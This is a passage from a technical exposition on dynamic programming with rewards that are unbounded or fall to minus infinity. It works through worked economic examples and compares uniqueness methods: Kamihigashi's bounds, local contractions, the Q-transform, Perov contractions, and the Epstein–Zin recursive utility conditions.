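The term with 0.83ⁿ falls as n rises, so the difference in brackets is always below 20 and the gain is below 6.3. For an empty business the gain is only 0.9·0.35·(V(1) − V(0)) ≈ 0.54. The gain from advertising is therefore always less than its cost, so V solves the optimality equation. V is never negative, so it passes the growth check. V is also the discounted sum from following the recommended policy, which is to never advertise, so V is the optimal value.

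If advertising costs 4, V no longer satisfies the optimality equation, because one step of advertising with five customers gains about 4.03. We can therefore rule out V as the optimal value without using either check. The owner should advertise in at least some states, and the optimal value is higher than V.

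## Rewards that are unbounded below

When rewards can fall without limit, the correct value is usually negative somewhere, so it no longer passes the growth check automatically. It may even be −∞ in some states. This case is common in economics. According to Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2021), in *Unbounded Dynamic Programming via the Q-Transform*, quantitative work most often uses the utility function c¹⁻ᵖ/(1−p) for consumption c, or ln c when p = 1. Utility falls to −∞ as consumption approaches zero if p = 1 or if p is greater than 1, which they call the empirically relevant case.

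### A growth model with log utility

Kamihigashi illustrates the difficulty with a small growth model. A stock x yields Ax. The owner keeps some amount y between 0 and Ax as her next stock and consumes the rest, which gives her a reward of ln(Ax − y). Nothing is random. The optimality equation is

V(x) = max over 0 ≤ y ≤ Ax of { ln(Ax − y) + γV(y) }.

Try V(x) = a·ln x + b. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives 1/(Ax − y) = γa/y, so she keeps the share γa/(1+γa) of her output. Putting this back into the equation leaves (1+γa)·ln x on the right, plus constants. The two sides match only if a = 1 + γa, so a = 1/(1−γ), and the share she keeps is simply γ. Solving for the constant gives

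V(x) = ln(x)/(1−γ) + [ln A + γ·ln γ + (1−γ)·ln(1−γ)]/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and A = 1.2, this is V(x) = 10·ln x − 14.28. She consumes 0.12x and her stock grows by 8% per period.

With a stock of 0 there is nothing to consume now or later, so V(0) = −∞. The formula gives the same value, but the function that equals −∞ everywhere also solves the equation, because every choice is then worth −∞.

### Why no weight function works

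The weight conditions require |r(s, a)| ≤ c·w(s) for every action. With log utility, someone with a stock of 1 can consume 0.01 for a reward of about −4.6, or 0.0001 for about −9.2. For any finite w(1), some feasible level of consumption is small enough to break the bound.

Boyd's version of the theorem avoids this first problem because it limits only T applied to zero, which here is ln(Ax), the largest reward available from x. The weight w(x) = 1 + |ln x| meets this requirement, since |ln(Ax)| never exceeds a fixed multiple of it. But the growth condition requires w(y) ≤ m·w(x) for every y she might keep, and this fails because 1 + |ln y| goes to infinity as y approaches 0. No other weight works, because w(y) would have to stay below m·w(x) for all small y and also grow at least in proportion to |ln(Ay)|.

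Restricting her actions fixes this. Suppose she must consume at least 5% of her output and keep at least 5%. With A = 1.2, her next stock is then between 0.06x and 1.14x, so |ln x| rises by at most |ln 0.06| ≈ 2.81 in one period, and every reward lies between ln(0.06x) and ln(1.14x). The weight 50 + |ln x| has a growth factor of about 1.056, so at γ = 0.9, γm ≈ 0.95, which is below 1. The weight 1 + |ln x| still fails because its growth factor is 3.81. At the same γ, it works only if the stock can change by no more than about 10% per period.

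The optimal plan consumes 10% and keeps 90%, which is within these limits, so they don't change the value. But the weight theorem then applies only to plans that obey the limits. We need a separate argument to show that no plan that breaks them does better.

### Trapping the value between two functions

For problems without randomness, Kamihigashi replaces the weight with two functions, a lower one L and an upper one U, with L ≤ U. Either may equal −∞ in some states. They must have four properties:

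- TL ≥ L.
- TU ≤ U.
- Along every path whose total discounted reward is above −∞, the lower limit of γᵗL(xₜ) is at least zero.
- Along every feasible path, the upper limit of γᵗU(xₜ) is at most zero.

(The lower and upper limits are the smallest and largest values that a sequence keeps coming close to.) By the theorem, the equation then has exactly one solution between L and U, the optimal value V*. Value iteration started from L rises to V* in every state.

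The proof uses the ordering of functions and needs no distance between them. Raising V never lowers TV, so T maps any function between L and U to another one between them. Let F be the smallest function that is at least as large as every f in this range with f ≤ Tf. Each such f satisfies f ≤ Tf ≤ TF, so F ≤ TF. Applying T again gives TF ≤ T(TF), so TF is itself one of these functions f, and TF ≤ F. Therefore TF = F. This argument is the Knaster–Tarski fixed point theorem, and it uses only the first two properties. It shows that a solution exists between L and U, but not that there is only one. Kamihigashi points out that in the chain without rewards, L and U could be two of the spurious solutions, with infinitely many others between them.

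The two limit conditions rule this out. Let V be any solution between L and U. If the owner always picks an action that nearly attains the maximum, with errors that add up to at most ε, then V(x₀) is at most the sum of her first t discounted rewards plus γᵗU(xₜ) + ε. By the last property, the term with U can't raise this bound in the limit, so V ≤ V*. Since V ≥ L, the third property ensures that V passes the growth check from the previous section, so V ≥ V*.

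For the growth model, we can write down both functions without solving anything. For L, take the value of a simple plan. If she keeps her stock constant, she consumes 0.2x forever, and

L(x) = 10·ln(0.2x) = 10·ln x − 16.09.

Since this plan is feasible, choosing the best first action can only improve on it, so TL ≥ L. For U, suppose she could consume her whole output every period and still have the stock grow by 20%. That would be worth

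U(x) = 10·ln x + 100·ln 1.2 = 10·ln x + 18.23,

and replacing both Ax − y and y by Ax in the optimality equation confirms that TU ≤ U.

No stock can exceed 1.2ᵗx₀ after t periods, so U(xₜ) grows at most linearly in t, and multiplying by γᵗ shrinks that growth to zero. For L, if a path's total is above −∞, its discounted rewards must tend to zero. The reward in period t is at most ln(1.2xₜ), so γᵗ·ln xₜ can't stay below any fixed negative number. All four properties hold. The formula 10·ln x − 14.28 lies between L and U and solves the equation, so it is the optimal value.

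The third property would fail if it had to hold on every path. Suppose she runs the stock down so fast that ln xₜ = −γ⁻ᵗ. Then γᵗV*(xₜ) tends to −10 rather than 0, even though V* is correct. The theorem excludes this path because her discounted rewards along it sum to −∞. Kamihigashi credits Le Van and Morhaim (2002) with the idea of excluding such paths.

The method also works when there is no formula to guess. Suppose the stock yields 1.1x below a threshold and 1.2x above it, as when a firm must reach a certain size to use a better technology. The value functions of the two linear models serve as L and U, so the value lies between 10·ln x − 22.98 and 10·ln x − 14.28 at every positive stock. The production function may jump any number of times between the two lines. Kamihigashi treats increasing returns in the same way, with output between two multiples of xᵃ for some a between 1 and 1/γ.

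Value iteration from U can fail even when all four properties hold. In a version of Kamihigashi's example, an agent can stay where he is, with reward −0.5 per step, or leave by a road of any length i. The step of leaving has reward 0, as do the next i steps, and every step after that has reward −γ⁻ⁱ. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth −5 and leaving immediately by any road is worth −9, so V* = −5 at the start. If value iteration begins at U = 0, the n-th iterate is the value of an n-step problem, in which the agent can avoid every negative reward by choosing a long enough road. The iterates at the start therefore stay at 0 and never approach −5. Starting from L avoids this because the iterates then increase, so their limit is a supremum, which can be interchanged with the supremum over paths.

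### Local contractions

In the linear growth model, the bounds L and U never differ by more than 34.33 at a positive stock. An ordinary contraction argument therefore works for the candidate functions between them. The distance between two candidates is their largest difference, and the contraction factor is 0.9. Choices that lead to −∞ do so under every candidate, so they don't affect the argument. With utility −1/c in place of ln c, the argument fails because the difference between the bounds grows without bound as the stock x approaches 0. The lower bound is the value of keeping the stock constant, −50/x, and the upper bound is the largest reward in a single period, −0.83/x.

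Rincón-Zapatero and Rodríguez-Palmero keep the contraction argument but measure distance differently. They cover the states with growing closed and bounded sets K₁, K₂, K₃, … and measure the distance between two continuous functions on each set separately. If no action leads out of Kⱼ, then T contracts by γ on Kⱼ, just as in a bounded problem. If this holds for every set, the equation has exactly one solution among all continuous functions, with no restriction on how fast they grow.

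If actions can lead from Kⱼ into Kⱼ₊₁ but no further, then the distance between TV and TW on Kⱼ is at most γ times the distance between V and W on Kⱼ₊₁. We can combine the distances on all the sets into a weighted sum, with weight c⁻ʲ on Kⱼ for some c > 1. Each set's weight is c times the next set's, so T multiplies the weighted sum by at most cγ. T is therefore a contraction if cγ < 1 and the largest one-period rewards on the sets grow slowly enough for their weighted sum to converge.

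Neither version works when V(0) = −∞. If the sets contain 0, the distance is meaningless there. If they avoid 0, a single bad choice can lead from any set to a stock smaller than every stock in the next one. For such problems the 2003 paper compares ratios. With utility −1/c, every value is negative, and the distance d between V and W is the largest value of |ln(V/W)|. The bounds −50/x and −0.83/x differ by a factor of 60 at every stock, so the distance between any two functions that lie within them is at most ln 60 ≈ 4.1.

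The contraction now comes from the convexity of T, since a maximum of averages never exceeds the average of the maxima. If V and W are at distance d, then V ≤ e⁻ᵈW, because both are negative. The function e⁻ᵈW is an average of W and the zero function with weights e⁻ᵈ and 1 − e⁻ᵈ, so

TV ≤ e⁻ᵈ·TW + (1 − e⁻ᵈ)·T0.

T0 is the best one-period reward, −0.83/x, and it is at least a sixtieth of TW in size. The ratio of TV to TW is therefore at least e⁻ᵈ + (1 − e⁻ᵈ)/60, and some algebra shows that the new distance is at most (1 − 1/60)·d. The factor is about 0.983 and doesn't depend directly on γ, although γ helps determine the bounds. The unique solution is −46.4/x. For log utility, which can be positive or negative, Rincón-Zapatero and Rodríguez-Palmero measure how far each function lies below a common upper bound, such as U(2x), and compare the functions by the ratios of these gaps.

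One step in the 2003 paper is wrong as stated. The step combines the distances on all the sets into a single distance and asserts that T contracts it by a fixed factor within any bounded family of functions. The operator that halves every function is a counterexample. If a function is zero on the first few sets and equals m further out, halving it multiplies its combined distance from zero by (1+m)/(2+m), which approaches 1 as m grows. The uniqueness result still holds, because contraction on each set separately is enough. A corrigendum appeared in 2009, and Martins-da-Rocha and Vailakis (2010) extended the theory to larger families of distances.

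The same paper gives another method for rewards that are finite but unbounded below. It caps the stock, solves the capped problem, and raises the cap. Suppose the reward in the previous section's stock example is −3x + y instead of −2x + y, where y is at most 2x. At γ = 0.9 the solutions of the capped problems give −3x, which is correct because the owner should take a single loss of 3x and carry nothing forward. The equation also has the solution 1.25x, which is wrong because no reward is positive. The natural weight 1 + x would require γ < 1/2, but the capping method works for every γ < 1.

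Random shocks make nested sets harder to find. An arbitrarily large shock can carry the state out of any bounded set, so the first stochastic versions in effect required bounded shocks. Rincón-Zapatero (2024) removes this requirement by taking the largest difference over a bounded set for the part of the state that the decision-maker controls, and averaging over the next value of the shock. The user has to find a sequence of bounds. The first covers the best current reward, and each later one covers the discounted expectation of the one before under the worst choice of action. If the bounds have a finite sum, the equation has one solution within them, and it is the optimal value. The theorem requires that actions don't influence the shocks. It also excludes rewards of −∞, and therefore the log growth model.

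### Solving for the continuation value

Ma and colleagues leave the distance alone and change the unknown. Let

C(s, a) = γE[V(s′)]

be the discounted value of continuing after action a in state s. (In Q-learning, the reinforcement learning method that gives the Q-transform its name, the corresponding quantity also includes the current reward.) The optimality equation becomes V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + C(s, a) }. Writing this for the next state and taking discounted expectations gives an equation for C alone:

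C(s, a) = γE[ max over a′ of { r(s′, a′) + C(s′, a′) } ].

The equation now takes the maximum before the expectation. It no longer includes the reward for today's action a, however negative, and the maximum drops tomorrow's very bad choices.

The method requires the best reward in each state to have an upper limit, and its expectation one step ahead to have a lower limit that holds for every current state and action. The operator on the right then maps bounded functions to bounded functions and contracts by γ, so the equation has exactly one bounded solution C. Under the usual continuity conditions, Ma and colleagues prove that V = max { r + C } is the optimal value and that a policy is optimal exactly when it attains this maximum. The proof is not immediate, because different functions V can have the same expectations and so lead to the same C.

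A saver with wealth x consumes c, earns a return R on the rest and then receives a random income e′, so her wealth next period is x′ = R(x − c) + e′. Her utility is −1/c, and her income each period is 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. However little she saves, she can consume at least her income next period, so the expected best reward is never below −(2 + 1)/2 = −1.5. C therefore lies between −0.9·1.5/(1−0.9) = −13.5 and 0. V still falls to −∞ as her wealth approaches zero, but only because of the current term −1/x. These bounds on C hold for any non-negative return R, even a random one.

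Income may come arbitrarily close to zero as long as its expected utility is finite. If income e′ is uniform between 0 and 1, the condition holds for log utility, because the expectation of ln e′ is −1, but fails for the utility function −1/e′, whose expectation is −∞.

Log utility also needs a bound on large rewards, which a weight function again provides. Here it only has to bound the best reward from above, because the lower bound on that reward's expectation handles very negative rewards. For log utility with uniform income and a fixed return of 1.05, the weight x + 10 has m = 1.05 and γm = 0.945. In general, the paper's linear weight requires γ times the expected return to be less than 1. If a fixed return violates this condition, the weight k + ln(1+x) still works for large enough k.

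The transform also covers discrete choices. In one of the paper's examples, an unemployed worker either accepts a wage for life or takes an outside option and waits for the next offer. Wages and outside options can both be arbitrarily close to zero. The transform still works if the expected utility of at least one of the two is bounded below, since the worker can always choose that one.

When nothing is random, the expectation covers a single outcome, so C is γV one period later. The transform then doesn't help in the log growth model, because if the owner keeps y, her best reward next period is ln(Ay), which has no lower limit as y approaches 0. Making A random doesn't help either, because the expected best reward is then ln y plus a constant. A fixed income of 0.5 per period does help, because next period's best reward is then at least ln 0.5. So the transform can work without randomness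 if next period's best reward has a lower limit that holds for every action today.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What to check | Log growth model | Random transitions | Value iteration converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamihigashi's interval | two functions and two limits | covered | no | from L, state by state |
| Local contractions (2003) | similar bounds, plus a ceiling, nested sets and continuity | covered | no | from any continuous start between the bounds, uniformly on each set in the ratio distance |
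| Stochastic local contractions (2024) | a convergent series of bounds | not covered | yes, if actions don't affect the shocks | from any start within the bounds, on average over shocks |
| Q-transform | an upper limit on the best reward and a lower limit on its expectation | not covered | yes | from any bounded C, with an error of at most a multiple of γⁿ |

When it applies, the Q-transform is the easiest method to check, as the one-line check for the savings problem shows, and its conclusion is the most useful for computation. Kamihigashi's theorem is only slightly harder to check in a problem without randomness. The known value of any feasible plan can serve as a trial L, and the value of an infeasible plan that is clearly better than any feasible one can serve as U.

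Kamihigashi objects to the contraction methods because uniqueness does not require a contraction. Their technical conditions already imply that any solution in the chosen class is the optimal value, and there is only one optimal value. He shows that a small part of the conditions of Martins-da-Rocha and Vailakis is enough for his own theorem. He accepts that their theorem also proves that the value is continuous and that value iteration converges from any continuous function in the interval. His theorem gives neither result directly, although properties such as monotonicity and concavity carry over from the iterates to their limit.

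Ma and colleagues object that Kamihigashi's theorem leaves out randomness and gives no rate of convergence. They find the local contraction theorems hard to interpret and their conditions laborious to verify. *Dynamic Optimal Choice When Rewards are Unbounded Below*, an earlier version of their work, suggests that these difficulties may be why applied economists have been slow to adopt the local contraction theorems. It also says that the Q-transform does not work for every problem.

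In one example from Rincón-Zapatero's 2024 paper, output grows by a factor of g with probability p and otherwise stays the same, and utility is bounded below. For g = 1.2 and p = 0.5, the older stochastic local contractions require a discount factor γ below 0.833, and weight functions require γ below 1/1.1, or about 0.909. His theorem also covers γ = 1/1.1. The Q-transform coincides with weight functions when rewards are bounded below, so it does no better here. In another example, a firm with capital x earns revenue zx − bx², where z is a random shock, and pays a quadratic cost to change x. A firm with a large x can choose a very large next capital stock, so the expected best reward has no lower bound. The Q-transform therefore fails, but Rincón-Zapatero finds suitable bounds for a range of discount factors.

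None of the three approaches, as they stand, covers a growth model with log utility, random productivity and no other income. The interval theorem and the 2003 local contractions do not allow randomness, the 2024 theorem does not allow rewards of −∞, and the Q-transform needs a lower limit that this model does not have. Harrison's idea of shifting the space of functions still works. With γ = 0.9, one writes the value as 10 times the log of current output plus an unknown bounded function. If ln A has a finite expectation, the equation for the bounded function is a contraction with factor 0.9. The shift requires knowing in advance how the value behaves near zero, which is possible in the log model but not in most others.

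## Discount factors that vary and future utility that enters nonlinearly

In many economic models, people's patience changes with the state of the economy. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, survey such models and note that some let the discount factor exceed 1 for a while. For example, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo used a value of 1.02 in a 2011 study of government spending. The usual requirement γ < 1 then fails in some states, but the discounted sum may still be finite.

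### A product of discounts

Let γ(s) be the discount factor in state s. The value equation becomes

V(s) = r(s) + γ(s)E[V(s′)],

and the reward at date t is multiplied by the product γ(X₀)γ(X₁)…γ(Xₜ₋₁). With finitely many states, define a matrix D whose entry for the move from s to s′ is γ(s) times the probability of that move. The value equation is then V = r + DV, and the discounted sum is

r + Dr + D²r + D³r + …

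The spectral radius ρ(D), the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of D, determines whether this sum converges. It is the long-run growth rate of the powers of D, in the sense that ‖Dᵗ‖¹ᐟᵗ tends to ρ(D), where ‖Dᵗ‖ is the largest row sum of Dᵗ. If ρ(D) < 1, then for any θ between ρ(D) and 1, ‖Dᵗ‖ is below θᵗ from some date on, so the sum converges for any rewards. The sum is also the only solution, because the difference h between any two solutions satisfies h = Dh = Dᵗh for every t, and Dᵗh tends to zero.

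If ρ(D) ≥ 1, the largest row sum of Dᵗ is at least 1 at every date. A constant reward of 1 then has an infinite discounted sum from at least one state.

Suppose there are two states, with discount factors of 1.02 and 0.9, and the process stays in its current state with probability 0.5. Then

D = [0.51 0.51; 0.45 0.45],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its spectral radius is 0.96. A reward of 1 per step is worth 26.5 from the patient state and 23.5 from the impatient one.

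Now let the process stay in its current state with probability 0.98. It still spends half its time in each state, so the long-run average discount factor is still 0.96. But the matrix is now

D = [0.9996 0.0204; 0.018 0.882],

and its spectral radius is about 1.003, so the discounted sum of constant positive rewards is infinite. The change from finite to infinite comes at a probability of 41/42, when the average stay in a state lasts 42 steps.

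The infinite expectation comes from rare, long stays in the patient state. A stay of at least n further steps there has probability 0.98ⁿ and multiplies later rewards by 1.02ⁿ, and the product of these, 0.9996ⁿ, shrinks very slowly as n grows. Along almost every path, however, the product of discount factors goes to zero at an average rate of about 4% per step, because the geometric mean of 1.02 and 0.9 is 0.958. A simulation could therefore easily suggest a finite value. Solving the value equation would also give finite values. Its only solution is −432.5 in the patient state and −57.5 in the impatient one, although every reward is positive.

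Stachurski and Zhang state the condition without a matrix, so it also covers infinitely many states. They call a discount process "eventually discounting" if, for some n, the expected product of the first n discount factors is below a fixed number less than 1 from every starting state. In the example with probability 0.5, the expected product from the patient state is 1.02 after one step and 0.979 after two, so the condition holds with n = 2. If the discount factors are independent over time, the condition depends only on their mean. With bounded rewards and the usual continuity conditions, Stachurski and Zhang prove that the optimality equation has one bounded continuous solution, that an optimal policy exists, and that value iteration converges.

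Their theorem assumes that actions do not affect the discount factor. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lets it depend on the current state, the action and the next state. The standard results hold if every discount factor is at most some constant b < 1, and the book also proves optimality under a weaker condition based on the spectral radius.

### A matrix in place of γm

Weight functions handle unbounded rewards when the product γm is below 1, where m is an upper bound on how fast the expected weight can grow in any state. This condition is demanding for an economy that alternates between fast and slow growth, because the fast periods alone can violate it. In *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions*, Toda replaces the single number γm with a matrix.

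The state in his model is a pair (x, z). The regime z takes finitely many values and follows a Markov chain that actions do not influence. The other part, x, may be unbounded and depends on the actions. Instead of one distance between two candidate functions V and W, he uses one for each regime:

d_z(V, W) = the largest value of |V(x, z) − W(x, z)|/w(x, z) over all x.

For each pair of regimes, let D(z, z′) be the product of three numbers: the probability of moving from z to z′, the discount factor for that move, and the largest factor by which the weight can grow during it under any action. When we subtract TW from TV, the rewards cancel as usual, and the list of distances satisfies

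d(TV, TW) ≤ D·d(V, W)

in every entry. If ρ(D) < 1, T is called a Perov contraction, after the mathematician who proved the underlying fixed-point theorem in 1964. Applying T k times replaces D with Dᵏ, which is small for large k, so some power of T is an ordinary contraction. The theorem follows: if |r| never exceeds a fixed multiple of w, and ρ(D) < 1, the optimality equation has exactly one solution bounded by a multiple of w. Value iteration converges to it, with an error that shrinks at any geometric rate slower than ρ(D).

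Toda applies the theorem to a saver whose only income is the return on her wealth x. If she consumes c, her wealth next period is R·(x − c), where the return R depends on the regime. Suppose her utility is 2√c and her discount factor is 0.95. The natural weight is √x, which grows by a factor of at most √R per period. Suppose also that R is 1.2 in expansions and 1 in recessions, and that each regime continues with probability 0.5. In an expansion, the discounted weight can grow by a factor of 0.95·√1.2 ≈ 1.04, so the condition γm < 1 fails. But ρ(D) is about 0.995, so the theorem still applies.

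If each regime continues with probability 0.9 instead, ρ(D) rises to about 1.003, and the optimal value is infinite because she can save everything until date T and then consume it all. Her expected discounted utility from this plan grows like ρ(D)ᵀ, so she can make it as large as she likes by waiting longer. Toda proves that, for power utility with an exponent between 0 and 1 and no other income, the value is always infinite when ρ(D) > 1. His condition is therefore almost necessary, and only the case ρ(D) = 1 remains open.

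An ordinary weight function can also work if it varies with the regime. In the example with probability 0.5, using the weight √x in recessions and multiplying it by √1.2 in expansions lowers γm to 0.995. Such multipliers exist whenever ρ(D) < 1, but with the matrix the user only has to compute an eigenvalue and doesn't have to find the multipliers.

### Nonlinear discounting

The value equation can also discount large and small future utilities differently. Bäuerle and colleagues study

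V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + E[δ(V(s′))] },

where δ is an increasing function in place of multiplication by γ. For example, people may discount gains and losses at different rates. The main requirement is that δ shrinks the difference between any two values: |δ(u) − δ(v)| ≤ g(|u − v|), with g(y) < y for every y > 0.

This condition is weaker than a contraction because the ratio g(y)/y can approach 1. Suppose δ(v) = ln(1+v) for v ≥ 0 and the reward is always 1. Then V = 1 + ln(1+V), whose only non-negative solution is about 2.15. The slope of δ approaches 1 as v approaches 0, so no constant below 1 bounds it for all v ≥ 0, but Matkowski's extension of Banach's theorem still applies. With unbounded rewards, Bäuerle and colleagues also need a weight function w. If its growth factor m exceeds 1, they require m·g(y) < y. The solution is unique among functions bounded by a multiple of w when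 w bounds the rewards above and below. If w bounds them only from above, the optimal value still solves the equation, but other functions may solve it too.

### When the recursion defines the utility

With additive rewards, the discounted sum defines the right value independently of the equation, so we can discard a spurious solution. A general recursion may have no such sum. Economists often start from a formula, called an aggregator, that combines today's consumption with future utility, and define utility as whatever satisfies the resulting equation.

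Bloise and colleagues show that this can leave the utility undetermined even when everything is bounded. Someone has an amount x of cake, between 0 and 1, and eats z of it now. The optimality equation is

V(x) = max over 0 ≤ z ≤ x of min{ x, γz + V(x−z) }.

If V(x) = γx, the second term in the minimum is γx for every z, so V solves the equation and every choice of z is optimal. If V(x) = x, the second term is x − (1−γ)z, which is largest at z = 0, where it equals x. This V is therefore also a solution, and its only optimal policy is never to eat. V(x) = kx is a solution for every k between γ and 1.

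The trouble comes from the policy of never eating, whose own equation, U(x) = min{x, U(x)}, holds for every function U with U(x) ≤ x for all x. The aggregator therefore doesn't determine the value of an uneaten cake. Future utility enters with a coefficient of 1, so it is not discounted.

Bloise and colleagues argue that this is the general pattern. Under their continuity conditions, the optimality equation has only one solution within given bounds if the equation for each fixed policy has only one solution within those bounds. So when there are several optimal values, the aggregator is consistent with several utilities. In their view, the Bellman equation is accurate, but the aggregator doesn't specify what the planner wants.

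If all these utilities are legitimate objectives, they recommend the greatest solution. It equals the best that any stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every date) can achieve under the greatest utility consistent with the aggregator. Some stationary policy always attains it. The least solution may lack such a policy, as another of their examples shows. It has a single state, values between −1 and 1, and three actions, which turn a future utility of V into the following utilities today:

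- Action a₁ gives √V if V ≥ 0 and −√|V| if V < 0.
- Action a₂ gives √(V+1) − 1.
- Action a₃ gives V/3 − 1/5.

The least solution of the optimality equation is 0, but no stationary policy attains it under the least utility. Always choosing a₁ or always choosing a₂ gives −1, and always choosing a₃ gives −0.3. The planner can get close to 0 by choosing a₂ for many periods and then a₃ forever. One period of a₂ raises the utility from −0.3 to about −0.16, two raise it to about −0.09, and each further period roughly halves the remaining gap to 0. The greatest solution is 1, and always choosing a₁ attains it under the greatest utility.

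Bloise and colleagues concede that the least solution can look more natural, because it can be interpreted as the limit of problems with longer and longer finite horizons. In the cake problem, value iteration from zero gives γx after one step and stays there. The greatest solution, x, assigns value to a cake that nobody ever eats. They defend the greatest solution on grounds of computation and the existence of policies, and their argument assumes that every utility consistent with the aggregator is a legitimate objective. Someone who values the cake only for eating it would reject that assumption.

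### Epstein–Zin preferences

The best-known nonlinear recursion comes from Epstein and Zin (1989). In ordinary discounted utility with a power function, a single number determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how much she dislikes uneven consumption over time. Epstein–Zin preferences separate the two:

V = [ (1−γ)·Cᵃ + γ·(E[V′ᵇ])ᵃᐟᵇ ]¹ᐟᵃ.

Here C is current consumption and V′ is next period's utility. The exponent a is 1 − 1/ψ, where ψ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing she is to shift consumption between dates. Her relative risk aversion is 1 − b. If a = b, then Vᵃ satisfies an ordinary value equation with reward (1−γ)Cᵃ.

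Extra solutions exist even without risk. Montrucchio and Stanca (2026), in *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility*, take consumption to be 1 forever, so that V = 1 is a solution. So is

Vₜ = (1 + Kγ⁻ᵗ)¹ᐟᵃ

for every K ≥ 0, where t is the date. The term Kγ⁻ᵗ is the familiar bubble, now inside a power. If K > 0, this solution grows without limit when 0 < a < 1 and shrinks to zero when a < 0. Either way, it does not stay between two positive multiples of consumption, and that requirement leaves only V = 1.

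When consumption grows by a constant factor g per period, we can look for a solution with V = vC for some constant v. The equation becomes vᵃ = (1−γ) + γgᵃvᵃ, so

vᵃ = (1−γ)/(1−γgᵃ).

This works only if γgᵃ < 1, which limits how fast consumption can grow when the elasticity is above 1 (a is positive) and how slowly it can grow when the elasticity is below 1 (a is negative).

With risk, Borovička and Stachurski (2017), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities*, replace g with a risk-adjusted long-run growth factor M, the limit of

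(E[(Cₙ/C₀)ᵇ])¹ᐟ⁽ᵇⁿ⁾

as n grows. Let Λ = γMᵃ. They assume that growth depends on a Markov state in a closed and bounded set, together with independent shocks, and that the state can get from anywhere to anywhere in some fixed number of steps. They then prove that a positive solution for V/C exists exactly when Λ < 1, and that it is unique among positive functions of the state with a finite mean. Value iteration converges to this solution from any such function when Λ < 1, and never converges to one otherwise.

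The theorem extends the fact that an increasing concave function on the positive numbers crosses the diagonal exactly once if it starts above and ends below. With finitely many states, M = ρ(K)¹ᐟᵇ, where ρ(K) is the spectral radius of the matrix K. Each entry of K is a transition probability multiplied by the expected value of (C′/C)ᵇ for that transition, where C′ is next period's consumption.

In an example with one fast-growth state, one slow-growth state and a risk aversion of 10, M is about 1.005. With an elasticity of 1.5 and γ = 0.998, Λ is about 0.9997, so there is one solution. (The paper prints 0.99567, but its parameters give 0.99967.) With an elasticity of 1.97 and γ = 0.999, both from another published model, Λ is about 1.0015, so there is no solution.

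### Unbounded growth states

Many models of long-run risk allow growth or its volatility to take arbitrarily large values. Borovička and Stachurski show that Λ < 1 is still necessary and sufficient for existence in such models, under an additional technical condition, but they do not prove uniqueness there. Christensen (2022), in *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness*, explains why truncating the states does not settle the matter. He studies the case of elasticity 1, where v = b·log(V/C) satisfies

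v = γ·log E[exp(v′ + b·log(C′/C))].

In one example, the logarithm of volatility, h, follows a normally distributed process. Any solution must grow at least as fast as a multiple of e²ʰ, which makes the expectation of exp(v′) infinite, so no solution exists. In another example, from published models of rare economic disasters, the disaster rate h is random and has no upper limit. Substituting v = k₀ + k₁h gives a quadratic equation for k₁, and for one published set of parameters both roots give valid solutions. If we cap the range of h at any level, however, each example has exactly one bounded solution, so a computer program that works on a finite grid would show neither problem.

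Christensen proves uniqueness when consumption growth has thin tails, meaning that for some exponent q > 1, the expectation of exp(|log(C′/C)|^q/c) is finite for every c > 0. Normally distributed growth satisfies this condition for any q below 2. Under this condition, there is exactly one solution among functions whose tails are thin in the same sense. The proof bounds the difference between two solutions by a discounted expectation under altered probabilities. Thin tails prevent these altered probabilities from outweighing the discounting in the long run.

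The disaster model fails this condition and has two solutions. Value iteration converges to the solution with the smaller root if it starts from a linear function whose slope is below the larger root, and diverges if the slope is above the larger root. When risk aversion exceeds 1, b is negative, so a smaller v means greater utility. The stable solution is then the one with greater utility, which Bloise and colleagues' rule would also select.

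For elasticities other than 1, Christensen proves existence but not uniqueness, and only when risk aversion and the elasticity both exceed 1. Montrucchio and Stanca prove uniqueness by limiting the risk-adjusted growth of consumption over one period, (E[(C′/C)ᵇ])¹ᐟᵇ. If the elasticity is above 1, this growth must stay between a fixed positive number and a fixed limit less than γ⁻¹ᐟᵃ in every state. If the elasticity is below 1, it must stay above a fixed limit greater than γ⁻¹ᐟᵃ in every state. Then, for positive risk aversion other than 1, exactly one solution stays between two positive multiples of consumption. Because these limits apply in every state, they are stricter than a condition on long-run growth such as Λ < 1, but they still allow consumption to be unbounded.

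In a standard two-state model of US consumption with γ = 0.95, risk-adjusted growth lies between 1.008 and 1.024 per period, and the conditions hold for every elasticity of at least 0.1 except 1. If growth is 5% faster in both states and risk aversion is 10, no solution exists for elasticities above about 9.7.

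## Computing and learning the value

Even when only one solution is right, someone still has to find its values. Value iteration does this by applying the operator T again and again to a starting guess V₀. For a fixed policy, k applications give

Vₖ(s) = E[r(X₀) + γr(X₁) + … + γᵏ⁻¹r(Xₖ₋₁)] + γᵏE[V₀(Xₖ)].

The discounted sum V* satisfies the same formula with V* in place of V₀, so the error is

Vₖ(s) − V*(s) = γᵏE[V₀(Xₖ) − V*(Xₖ)].

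If V₀ = 0, the error after k iterations is the part of the discounted sum after step k, which tends to zero whenever the absolute-value test succeeds. If V₀ = V* + αh, where h is the difference between two solutions, the error stays at αh(s) however many iterations are run.

This can happen even when the initial guess isn't a solution. On the customer chain, h grows like 3.61ⁿ. Starting from 3.61ⁿ (using the exact root, not the rounded 3.61), value iteration converges to V* + 4.5h, which gives an empty business a value of about 8.4 instead of 3.8. Starting from 3.5ⁿ, it converges to V*, although the error eventually shrinks by only 2% per step. Starting from 4ⁿ, it diverges, and the error grows by about 7% per step.

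### When to stop

The table shows value iteration on the customer chain, starting from zero.

| Steps | Empty business | 10 customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 18.55 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 25.84 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 53.26 |
| 20 | 3.22 | 61.32 |
| 50 | 3.80 | 62.55 |
| Discounted sum | 3.82 | 62.58 |

In practice the last row is unknown, and the user has to judge the error from the iterates. Suppose T contracts by κ = γm in a weighted norm. Then

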